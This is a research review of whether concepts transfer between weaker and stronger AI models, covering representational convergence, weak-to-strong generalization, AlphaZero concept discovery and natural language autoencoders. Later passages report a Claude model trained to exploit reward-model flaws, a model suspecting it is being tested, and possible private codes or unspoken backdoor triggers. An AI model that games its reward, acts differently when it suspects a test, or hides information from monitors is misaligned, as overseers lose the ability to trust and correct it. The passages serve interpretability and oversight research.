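In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks differ in training data, objective and type of input. The main evidence came from giving images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each pair, the researchers found the image's nearest neighbours in the vision model and the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, then counted how many matched. More capable models had more neighbours in common.

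There is also a theoretical argument, which Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, summarise. Suppose a model with unlimited capacity learns to tell which items occur together. For some training objectives, the inner product of its vectors for two items is then

$$\langle f(x), f(x') \rangle = \log \frac{P(x, x')}{P(x)\,P(x')} + \text{constant} .$$

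The right-hand side depends on the data, not the model, so two such models would have the same inner products up to a constant. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) proves that if two sets of concept vectors have identical inner products, a linear map carries one set exactly onto the other. Complete convergence would therefore make concept transfer perfect.

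Bangachev and colleagues doubt that real models reach this limit. Models are trained on different data, and their vectors have at most a few thousand entries, while the formula describes co-occurrences among billions of items. Such vectors could match the formula only if its values had a much simpler structure, and the researchers know of no evidence for that.

Width matters especially when one model is weaker than the other. If two models approximate the same table of inner products as closely as their widths allow, measured by squared error, each keeps the table's largest principal components. A model with 2,304 dimensions keeps the first 2,304 components, and one with 3,584 keeps those and the next 1,280. Principal components are uncorrelated, so a linear map from the narrower model cannot predict the extra 1,280. The larger model therefore still has strong-only concepts, even though both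 models have converged on the same target. The extra components account for the least variance, but they could still be important.

### Calibrated tests of convergence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures exaggerate convergence. One of these is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all pairwise similarities at once. In terms of the covariance matrices used earlier, its linear version is

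$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|C_{SW}\|^2}{\|C_{WW}\|\,\|C_{SS}\|} ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Unrelated models score above zero, and wider models score higher. With 1,024 items and about 100 effective dimensions in each model, chance alone gives a CKA of about 0.10. The chance level for overlap among ten nearest neighbours is about 0.01 at any width. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which gives deeper models more chances of a high one.

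To correct for both effects in 204 pairs of vision and language models, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions, recomputed the highest score many times, and measured how far the real score exceeded this baseline. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on distances or global structure, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

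*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that this comparison mixes two questions, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper added a global measure that ignores distances, the overlap between the two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all items. On the same 204 pairs, this overlap also generally rose with capability.

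You et al. then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the models. At a setting where a link whose length differs by 10% counts for 39% of its full weight, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. This is roughly what one would expect if the distances typically differed by about 10%. Stricter settings also flattened the rise in scores with model capability. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

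Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) question both conclusions in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that two models' trees shared. Tree overlap is therefore mostly another measure of local agreement.

Shi, Han and colleagues criticize the calibration because the chance level of CKA differs between layers. Calibrating the highest score subtracts roughly the highest chance level, which may come from a different pair of layers. For the first LLaMA models, this turned an upward trend with model size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). When the team compared fixed layers, at the middle or the end of the models, calibration did not reverse the trend. They consider global convergence between models an open question.

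These tests compare vision with language, whereas concept transfer usually connects two language models. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 language models by correlating the distances each model assigns between sentences. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 over the closest pairs. This doesn't contradict Gröger and colleagues, who asked how agreement changes with capability. Part of the gap may be statistical, because distances between close sentences vary so little that a small amount of noise can reorder them.

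They also changed the sentences given to one of the two models. Reversing who did what, from "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president", hardly reduced the agreement. Changing a negation reduced it from 0.43 to 0.18. When both models read lists of invented words, the correlation was still 0.31. Two models can therefore have similar geometry largely because they respond similarly to the words themselves, and a high score doesn't show that they share finer concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two models represent the same thing.

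### Why shared neighbours do not guarantee a linear map

Two models can agree on which texts are neighbours, even at every scale, without a linear map existing between them. Suppose the weak model represents how positive a text is by a single number $\theta$, from −90° for very negative to 90° for very positive. The strong model represents the same text as $(\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$, a point on a half circle. Its second entry is highest for neutral texts, so it measures neutrality.

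The distance between two texts in the strong model is $2\sin(|\theta - \theta'|/2)$, which grows with their distance in the weak model. Every text therefore has the same neighbours in the same order in both models, and the spanning trees are identical. If the texts are spread evenly over the range, the best affine map explains 99% of the variance of the first entry and none of the second. As a text becomes more positive, its neutrality rises if the text is negative and falls if it is positive. A separate linear map would work well within each small neighbourhood, but no single linear map works for all of them.

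Differences in training can distort distances in this way. Shi, Han and colleagues study an idealised case in which two models learn the same relations with different training objectives. With enough data, all distances have the same order in both models, but where one has squared distance $D$, the other has $2(1 - e^{-D/2t})$, with $t$ a constant of the training objective. This compresses large distances but not small ones.

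Conversely, a perfect linear map can exist between models whose neighbours differ. In the earlier example where the strong model stores $(x, y)$ as $(10x, y)$, a linear map loses nothing. But the strong model's distances depend almost entirely on $x$, and if $x$ and $y$ are uncorrelated with equal variance, the CKA is only 0.71. Shi, Han and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple linear network. Two training runs on the same data can reach equally good solutions related by an invertible linear map, yet their CKA is almost surely below 1. A low global similarity score is therefore weak evidence against transfer. The variance a map explains on new texts is a more direct measure.

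Analogies might seem to provide the missing linear structure. If "king" minus "queen" equals "man" minus "woman" in both models, one could expect a linear map to connect them. Gideoni and colleagues disprove this with four concepts:

| Concept | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 1) |
| B | 2 | (2, 1) |
| C | 3 | (3, 2) |
| D | 4 | (4, 2) |

In both models, A minus B equals C minus D. But D is four times A only in the first model, so no linear map takes the first model's vectors to the second's. Adding an offset does not help, because the second entry of the second model's vectors is 1 for A and B but 2 for C and D. The first model lacks the information in that entry, but the analogy still holds because the entry cancels when B is subtracted from A and D from C.

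They also give the exact condition. A linear map that sends every concept vector $v_i$ to its counterpart $w_i$ exists if and only if, for all numbers $a_i$,

$$\sum_i a_i v_i = 0 \quad \text{implies} \quad \sum_i a_i w_i = 0 .$$

Every linear relation among the weak model's vectors must also hold in the strong model. With 10,000 concepts in 2,304 dimensions, there are at least 7,696 independent relations. The condition fails if the weak model gives two concepts the same vector and the strong model gives them different vectors.

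Gideoni and colleagues show that typical vision and language models don't meet the condition, because many analogies that hold in text do not hold in images. They expect this to persist at any scale, since images and captions contain different information. Two language models can be trained on the same texts, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

### What convergence would say about a weak model

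Strong models could converge completely without a weak model having their concepts. If models become more similar as they get stronger, weaker models are further from convergence. Several results also suggest that the weaker model in a pair limits the agreement. When Gröger and colleagues compared video models with language models, agreement stayed low for small video models, however large the language model was. Bangachev and colleagues compared 435 pairs of representations and found that similarity was higher when the smaller of the two models' training sets was larger.

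Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, report a similar pattern for language models alone. They measured how the activations for about 1,000 words shifted between a neutral prompt and prompts about, for example, the feelings or situations each word evokes. Models whose shifts were more similar to those in Qwen2.5-32B, the most capable model in the study, tended to score higher on the exam benchmark MMLU (correlation 0.78). The correlation between this similarity and model size was 0.31 and not statistically significant. The researchers cannot rule out that the more capable models simply had better training data.

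This study also gives the best evidence for convergence between language models. Most pairs of models scored above 0.7 through most of their layers on a measure of how similarly they relate concepts to each other. The similarities between word shifts in one model also helped predict the shifts of new words in another. However, the prediction is a weighted average of shifts already measured in the second model, and only the weights come from the first.

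Bangachev and colleagues propose that models converge because they all represent which attributes each object has, and that they do so linearly. They trained SAEs on models with up to 4 billion parameters and found that neighbour overlap was usually higher between SAE features than between the original activations. Their model of an activation is

$$f(x) = A\,(z \odot m) + \eta .$$

The list $z$ records which attributes the object has and is the same for every model. The strengths $m$, the attribute directions in $A$ and the noise $\eta$ depend on the model, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If two models had equal strengths and no noise, and the first model's attribute directions were linearly independent, a linear map would convert the first model's representations exactly into the second's. But the theory assumes that every model represents each attribute of an object with at least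 some minimum strength. Like Bello and colleagues' universal feature space, it therefore assumes there are no strong-only concepts.

They compared language models with text-embedding models on single English words, in groups of 500 from common to rare. Neighbour overlap fell as the words became rarer, roughly linearly in $1/\sqrt{\text{frequency}}$. They attribute this to noise, since models learn rare words from fewer examples. Strong-only concepts are probably rare too, so we may not be able to infer much about them from high average agreement.

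### Building a new concept from shared ones

The weak model may lack a concept but have the concepts that make it up. If the missing concept is a weighted sum of shared concepts, such as $q = a_1 z_1 + a_2 z_2$, and the weak model represents $z_1$ and $z_2$ linearly, its activations predict $q$ perfectly. The map can then transfer $q$, even if the strong model has a separate direction for it. In an example from Gideoni and colleagues, the vector for zebra is the sum of the vectors for horse and stripes. If this holds in both models and the map is right for horse and stripes, it is also right for zebra, even if no text in the fitting data mentions zebras.

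Researchers tested something close to this by connecting vision and language models that each already had a concept, such as pizza or umbrella, while leaving that concept out of the paired training data. A combined model with 7 billion parameters named the omitted concepts in only 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% when the data included them. It described one pizza as a large, round pie with a crust. The component concepts had transferred, but the model did not combine them into the omitted one. Transfer between two language models may work better, since both learn from text.

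Other combinations are not weighted sums. Let $z_1$ be 1 if a remark uses positive words and 0 if not, and let $z_2$ be 1 if the event it describes is good. Suppose a remark is ironic when exactly one of these is 1, as when someone says "wonderful" about a flat tyre. This combination is called exclusive-or:

$$q = z_1 + z_2 - 2 z_1 z_2 .$$

If all four combinations are equally common, irony is just as frequent with positive words as without them, and just as frequent for good events as for bad ones. It is uncorrelated with both ingredients, so a linear map explains none of it. A linear probe on $z_1$ and $z_2$ also fails. Its score $w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + b$ would have to satisfy

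$$b < 0, \qquad w_1 + b > 0, \qquad w_2 + b > 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b < 0 .$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, while adding the other two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0$, so no such probe exists.

A concept that requires both ingredients is easier to detect, because a probe that adds $z_1$ and $z_2$ and sets the threshold at 1.5 is always right. But if the strong model has a separate direction for the combination, the map may still predict little of that direction's strength. The table assumes that the two ingredients are independent and equally common.

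| How often each ingredient is present | Variance explained: sum | Both present | Exactly one present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| 10% | 100% | 18% | 78% |
| 1% | 100% | 2% | 98% |

When the two ingredients are rare, their exclusive-or becomes easier to predict, because they seldom occur together and their sum is then nearly always right. The map still fails on the few texts that contain both, which may be the ones a researcher cares about. A concept that requires both ingredients becomes harder to predict, because most texts with one ingredient lack the other.

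In real models, context seems to act only partly by addition. If a prompt added the same vector to every word, all the shifts Hu and colleagues measured would point the same way, but a typical shift was about 38 to 50° away from the average direction, depending on the model and layer.

A researcher who knows how a concept is built from shared concepts can get around these limits. To detect irony, they could transfer the two probes separately and check whether exactly one responds. To steer towards a concept that combines two shared ones, they could add both vectors at an early layer and let the strong model's later layers combine them. But if no one has identified the concept, the combination is unknown. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs and more than 700 billion triples, and nothing in the weak model indicates which of them the strong model uses. Some concepts found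 only in the strong model may also depend on components that the weak model lacks.

### Letting the strong model correct the pointer

Wentworth's detective-story puzzle relies on the idea that a weak model only needs to indicate roughly which concept is meant. Researchers at OpenAI tested a version of this idea in 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They measured the share of the performance gap that the larger model, called the student, recovered:

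$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}} .$$

The supervisor is the small model, and the ceiling is the large model's performance when trained on correct labels. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes.

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. The largest student recovered about 25% with the smallest supervisor. This rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where those answers contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% with supervisors close to their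 own size. Students recovered only about 10% when learning to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model may not represent this task clearly before training.

They also found signs that the student moves towards the true concept. A linear probe trained on correct labels was 72% accurate on the original large model and 78% accurate after the model had been trained on weak labels. A large model trained fully on correct labels was 82% accurate. In an experiment with image models, they left the stronger model unchanged and trained only a linear probe on its activations, using a much weaker model's labels. This recovered about 40 to 60% of the gap.

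That experiment is closely related to transferring a probe. A researcher could score the fitting data with the weak model's probe, then train a probe on the strong model to predict those scores by least squares. The result would be exactly the transferred probe. Transferring a probe is therefore a linear form of weak-to-strong generalization, with the same strengths and weaknesses. Retraining the whole strong model, or rewarding its confidence, can change the result.

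Balasubramanian and colleagues later transferred a mathematics vector from a smaller model to a larger one. Their result suggests that refinement can work for steering as well, since the smaller model supplied only the direction and the ability came from the larger model.

### When the student keeps the proxy

Whether a strong student improves on its weaker supervisor depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose a supervisor judges whether arguments are sound and is wrong 29.5% of the time. It represents soundness, but with random noise unrelated to anything in the student's activations. The student cannot predict this noise, so the noise averages out over many examples. If the student represents soundness exactly, it recovers a sharper version of the shared concept and ends up making no mistakes.

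The second supervisor is the weak model from the earlier example, which represents polish but not soundness. It makes systematic mistakes because it approves every polished argument. If the strong model also represents polish exactly, the student can reproduce the labels perfectly by using polish, but then it is also wrong 29.5% of the time. Training on more examples only makes the student match the weak model more closely.

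Between these extremes, the result depends on how clearly the strong model represents the proxy. In the table, polish and soundness still have a correlation of 0.6, but the strong model's polish entry now has added noise, while its soundness entry is exact. The student is a linear probe trained on the supervisor's scores.

| Noise variance in the strong model's polish entry | Correlation of student's score with soundness | Student's errors |
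|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 29.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 28.4% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 22.1% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 10.1% |
| Polish not represented | 1.00 | 0% |

The strong student model corrects its weaker supervisor's errors when it represents the true concept more clearly than the proxy. This condition is hard to meet, because a more capable model would probably represent a proxy as simple as polish at least as well as a weaker model does.

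If the strong model's activations form separate groups for sound and unsound arguments, a student that draws its boundary between groups will classify every argument correctly, as long as the supervisor labels most of each group correctly. But if the activations are also grouped by polish, the boundary between polished and unpolished arguments fits the supervisor's labels better. Rewarding confidence doesn't determine which boundary the student learns, since it could be equally confident with either.

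In practice, student models do copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Larger students agreed less, and rewarding confidence lowered agreement further, which suggests that part of the improvement came from ignoring the supervisors' mistakes.

They warn that this may not continue when humans supervise more capable models. The student models in their experiments had not been trained to imitate small models, but language models learn from so much human writing that they may become very good at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones. The human proxy would then be as clear to the student as polish is in the first row of the table. They also note that many of their tasks probably appeared in some form in the students' training data, which may have made the right concepts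 easier to bring out.

Testing the student on arguments that are polished but unsound, or sound but unpolished, would show whether it has learned polish or soundness. A careful reader may be able to choose and label such arguments, but no one could do the same for a concept that no human has.

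## Reaching superhuman concepts without a weaker model's label

Transfer starts from examples that someone has labelled. A superhuman concept is one that a model uses but no human yet has, so nobody can label texts for it. Weak models can't provide a starting point either, so the search has to begin in the strong model's own activations.

When researchers look for a known concept, labels guide the search and show whether it succeeded. To discover an unknown concept, they need some other reason to pick out a direction, and then they have to work out what it represents. Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders can supply thousands of candidate directions, but most of the features that Lindsey and colleagues found in only one of two models had no obvious meaning. People can check an interpretation only if it lets them predict whether the concept applies to a new case, or what the model will do there.

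The forum post *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* connects this task to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. It cites an argument by Collin Burns, who led the weak-to-strong experiments, that methods for finding concepts without labels should keep working on superhuman systems. The most complete attempt at this so far is in chess.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any human. Even so, McGrath and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that they could read many human chess concepts from its activations with simple probes. Most of these concepts became readable during the period of training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed fastest.

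Human concepts may be harder to read from a network's deeper layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65% in its deeper layers. The deeper layers might contain concepts that people lack, or they might keep less information about the position once the network has nearly settled on a move.

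### Searching for concept vectors

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; earlier preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and humans do not. Their definition of superhuman knowledge includes new ways of using familiar ideas as well as entirely new ones.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and proposes moves, with a tree search that tries out continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a plan has a reason, and that this reason corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. For a given position, they took the continuation AlphaZero preferred and compared it with continuations it judged clearly worse. They then looked for a vector $v$ that scores the preferred line higher at every move:

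$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and } j .$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ is the activation at the same depth in a worse line that branches off at move $j$. The norm $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, and minimising it favours vectors with few nonzero entries. The inequality reverses for plans that prevent something.

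The zero vector also satisfies these inequalities, so in practice they need a margin, such as a difference of at least 1. Suppose the preferred line's activation exceeds the worse line's by $(2, 0, 1)$ after one move and by $(2, 1, 0)$ after two. The smallest vector in L1 norm with that margin is then $(0.5, 0, 0)$, whose only nonzero entry is the one where the preferred line's activation is higher after both moves.

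Finding such a vector is only weak evidence that it represents a concept. The layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 entries, so a vector can fit a small set of arbitrary inequalities, just as a probe can fit random labels when it is trained on too few texts. Many of the vectors will therefore fit only one position.

To improve their chances of finding new concepts, the researchers focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 Elo points ahead, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one, so these positions should involve things AlphaZero learned late. To choose the layers, they ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network and counted the dimensions each set of activations spanned. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and human games 7,857.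 At least 412 of the dimensions in AlphaZero's games were therefore missing from the human sample, although the raw positions were no more varied. The count treats weak and strong directions equally, so it is only a rough sign that the layer might contain new concepts.

### Filtering by teaching and by novelty

Schut and colleagues kept a candidate only if they could teach it to another AI agent. For each vector, they collected new positions, called prototypes, in which AlphaZero's preferred line also satisfied the inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

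Students taught this way improved much faster than students taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 further training steps of self-play. But they also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions, so prototypes may help partly because they are good training material for chess in general.

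The student is a weak model that lacks the concept at first. Teaching changes the student's weights until it can use the concept, while a fitted map leaves them unchanged. Teaching therefore gets around the limit on maps, but only because the strong model supplies both the examples and the answers.

The teaching stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues then tested novelty by asking whether a vector was easier to rebuild from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, $u_i^A$, than from those in human games, $u_i^H$. Since each set of directions is orthonormal, the difference between the two reconstruction errors simplifies to

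$$\text{novelty}(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(v^\top u_i^A\big)^2 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(v^\top u_i^H\big)^2 .$$

They accepted a vector if this difference was positive, however small, for every number of directions $k$ they tried. The test removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both stages.

The novelty score measures what happens in human games rather than what humans know. Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network. If AlphaZero represents a concept in positions from human games, the concept's direction appears in the human set, and the test may reject it even if no player has noticed the concept. A plan that grandmasters know but rarely get to play could pass. The comparison may also favour accepting a concept, because the concept vectors came from AlphaZero's games.

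### Teaching four grandmasters

For the final test, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world championship title holders. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

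| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and the overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepared a pawn sacrifice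 in front of White's king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before teaching and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues say it is unclear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They compared the concept's vector with vectors for known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these links don't define the concept. The grandmaster seems to have learned to use part of it before anyone could say what it was. Anyone can check this form of meaning by giving the learner new positions and counting how many of the learner's moves match AlphaZero's.

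The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts is modest. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, although the experiment with AI students included one. The grandmasters may therefore just have learned to look for stranger moves, a possibility that Schut and colleagues raise. The average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, because eight improvements, two declines and a total gain of 11 puzzles across the 13 concepts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero.

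The method also depends on features of chess that other fields lack. AlphaZero's search ranks the alternatives at every move, which provides the contrasts for the inequalities, and the result of the game is a clear measure of success. Even in chess, the method looks only for sparse, linear vectors and assumes that one concept explains each plan.

### Readers that describe activations in words

AlphaZero can't explain its plans because it never learned a language. A language model might be able to put its own activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of networks to do this. Vitenko's tool for Qwen3 is similar, but it reads larger models through a map from a small one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a separate pair for each model they studied, so what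 a weaker model represents does not limit the descriptions.

Both networks begin as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser $V$, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description of at most about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor $R$, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average error

$$E\,\big\| h - R(V(h)) \big\|^2 .$$

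The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a smaller error.

This objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. When the researchers started from copies of the model, the verbaliser produced nonsense. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and guess what a language model reading them would be thinking about, and trained both networks on these guesses first. After this training, the networks could explain 30 to 40% of the variance in activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60 and 80%, with a penalty to keep the verbaliser's writing close to its starting point.

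The verbaliser's descriptions can reveal things that nobody labelled for it. One test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training. This version had learned about the flaws from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the verbaliser on ordinary text that did not include these documents, yet its descriptions sometimes named the study. AI agents using the verbaliser could find the cause of the Haiku model's behaviour without access to that model's training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on similarly general text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for exploiting the reward model.

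This is a discovery because the investigating agents did not know the concept in advance. But an English description of the concept already existed, and the model had been trained on it.

Researchers can also test a description by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse and changed other words to match. They reconstructed an activation from each version and used the difference as a steering vector. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time.

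### Fluency does not provide a dictionary

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a related difficulty in a 2020 post titled *Unsupervised translation as an (intent) alignment problem*. Suppose a language model trains on large amounts of English and Klingon text, with no translations between them, and becomes fluent in both. It seems to have what it needs to translate, but no person speaks both languages, so nobody can produce correct translations to train it on or judge the ones it offers. If people reward translations that sound sensible, the model may learn to write sensible English that has little to do with the Klingon.

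A strong model's activations are like the Klingon here, and its descriptions of them are like the English. Reconstruction may seem to solve the problem, since a bad description should make the activation harder to recover. But reconstruction only requires the two networks to agree with each other. Let $\sigma$ be any reversible rewriting of descriptions, such as swapping the words "sound" and "polished" throughout. If the verbaliser applies the swap and the reconstructor undoes it, the result is the same as before:

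$$R\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(V(h)))\big) = R(V(h)) .$$

The error is the same, even though every sound argument is now described as polished. Only the starting point and the penalty for moving away from it favour the words' ordinary meanings. In natural language autoencoders, the starting point is Claude's guesses, which serve as the missing dictionary.

Researchers in the MATS training programme tested how much these guesses matter in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026). They trained one pair of networks for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the usual pair explained 70% of the variance and the pair trained from false guesses explained 68%. A Claude model judged 7.6% of the usual verbaliser's claims about the text to be true, compared with 0.7% for the verbaliser trained from false guesses.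 Reinforcement learning had also made the usual verbaliser less truthful, since 21% of its claims were true beforehand.

The experiment shows that good reconstruction is no evidence that a description is true. It is weaker evidence that the networks had developed a private code, because Claude's false guesses still nearly always included the correct last word of the text, and the end of a description seems to matter most. A pair of networks that learned only from the final paragraph of each guess explained 67% of the variance. The study also used one fairly small model. For Claude Opus 4.6, where the verbaliser explained less of the variance, 64% of the verbaliser's claims about a text's theme were true, as were 24% of its claims about specific details.

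Training does remove some errors. When the MATS researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess, reinforcement learning eliminated it within 100 steps. The sentence used up space and carried no information about the activation. The pressure to drop uninformative text does not remove a consistent mistranslation, which carries as much information as a correct translation.

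### A concept that has no word

When a concept has no word, the verbaliser can describe it as a combination of familiar concepts, which may work if it really is such a combination. It can also name the nearest familiar concept, but then people get a proxy, as they do when a map replaces soundness with polish. Or it can leave the concept out and use its limited space for something easier to express.

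In principle, the two networks could develop a new word. But the word doesn't help the verbaliser until the reconstructor can interpret it, and the reconstructor can't learn to interpret it until the verbaliser uses it consistently. A familiar word could gradually take on a new meaning instead, although the penalty discourages this. People reading the description would then have to learn the new meaning from examples, much as the grandmasters did. Schut and colleagues note that a truly new concept may need a new term, because any description in existing words will make it resemble existing ideas.

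Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French, all of which kept their ordinary meaning. Reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is evidence against hidden codes, but it also suggests that the descriptions contain little about concepts that ordinary language can't express. Those concepts are more likely to be in the 20 to 40% of the variance that the descriptions fail to explain, along with everything else the tool misses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can't put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

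A correct description of a superhuman concept would still be hard to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they used descriptions to detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so they changed conditions that should raise or lower it. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often when the prompts were more realistic. Using steering vectors to push the model toward or away from suspicion also made these mentions more or less frequent. The researchers could choose these conditions because they understood what it means to suspect a test. They would not know which conditions to change for a concept that no human has.

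### Checking the result instead of the concept

Sometimes people can rely on what a model produces without sharing its concepts. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture concerns puzzles whose rules each link two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. It states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can be satisfied at once from those in which almost none can. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems believed to have no fast solution. Scott Aaronson reported that month in his blog post *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

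The proof has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People write the statement of the theorem using definitions they already understand. The proof may introduce any number of new ideas, but each must be defined in terms of earlier ones, and every step must follow by fixed rules. A small program applies these rules, so nobody has to know why the new construction is a good idea, or what to call it, to check the proof.

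The result is useful even to someone who never studies the proof. Quanta Magazine's 2018 article *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* described an earlier theorem that, if the conjecture were true, a single standard technique, semidefinite programming, would be the best approach to a wide range of problems. Researchers can now rely on this conclusion, which they could state in their own terms long before the proof existed.

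Such checks also work on a large scale. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that day, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), and later withdrew three, all from the group without Lean proofs. Understanding the proofs takes much longer. *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* (2026), a Romanian news report on Aaronson's reaction to that autumn's results, mentions a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis with about 17.4 million lines and notes that people may need years to understand such proofs fully. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners have warned in an open letter that the race to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematics, the Hindustan Times reported in *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* (2026).

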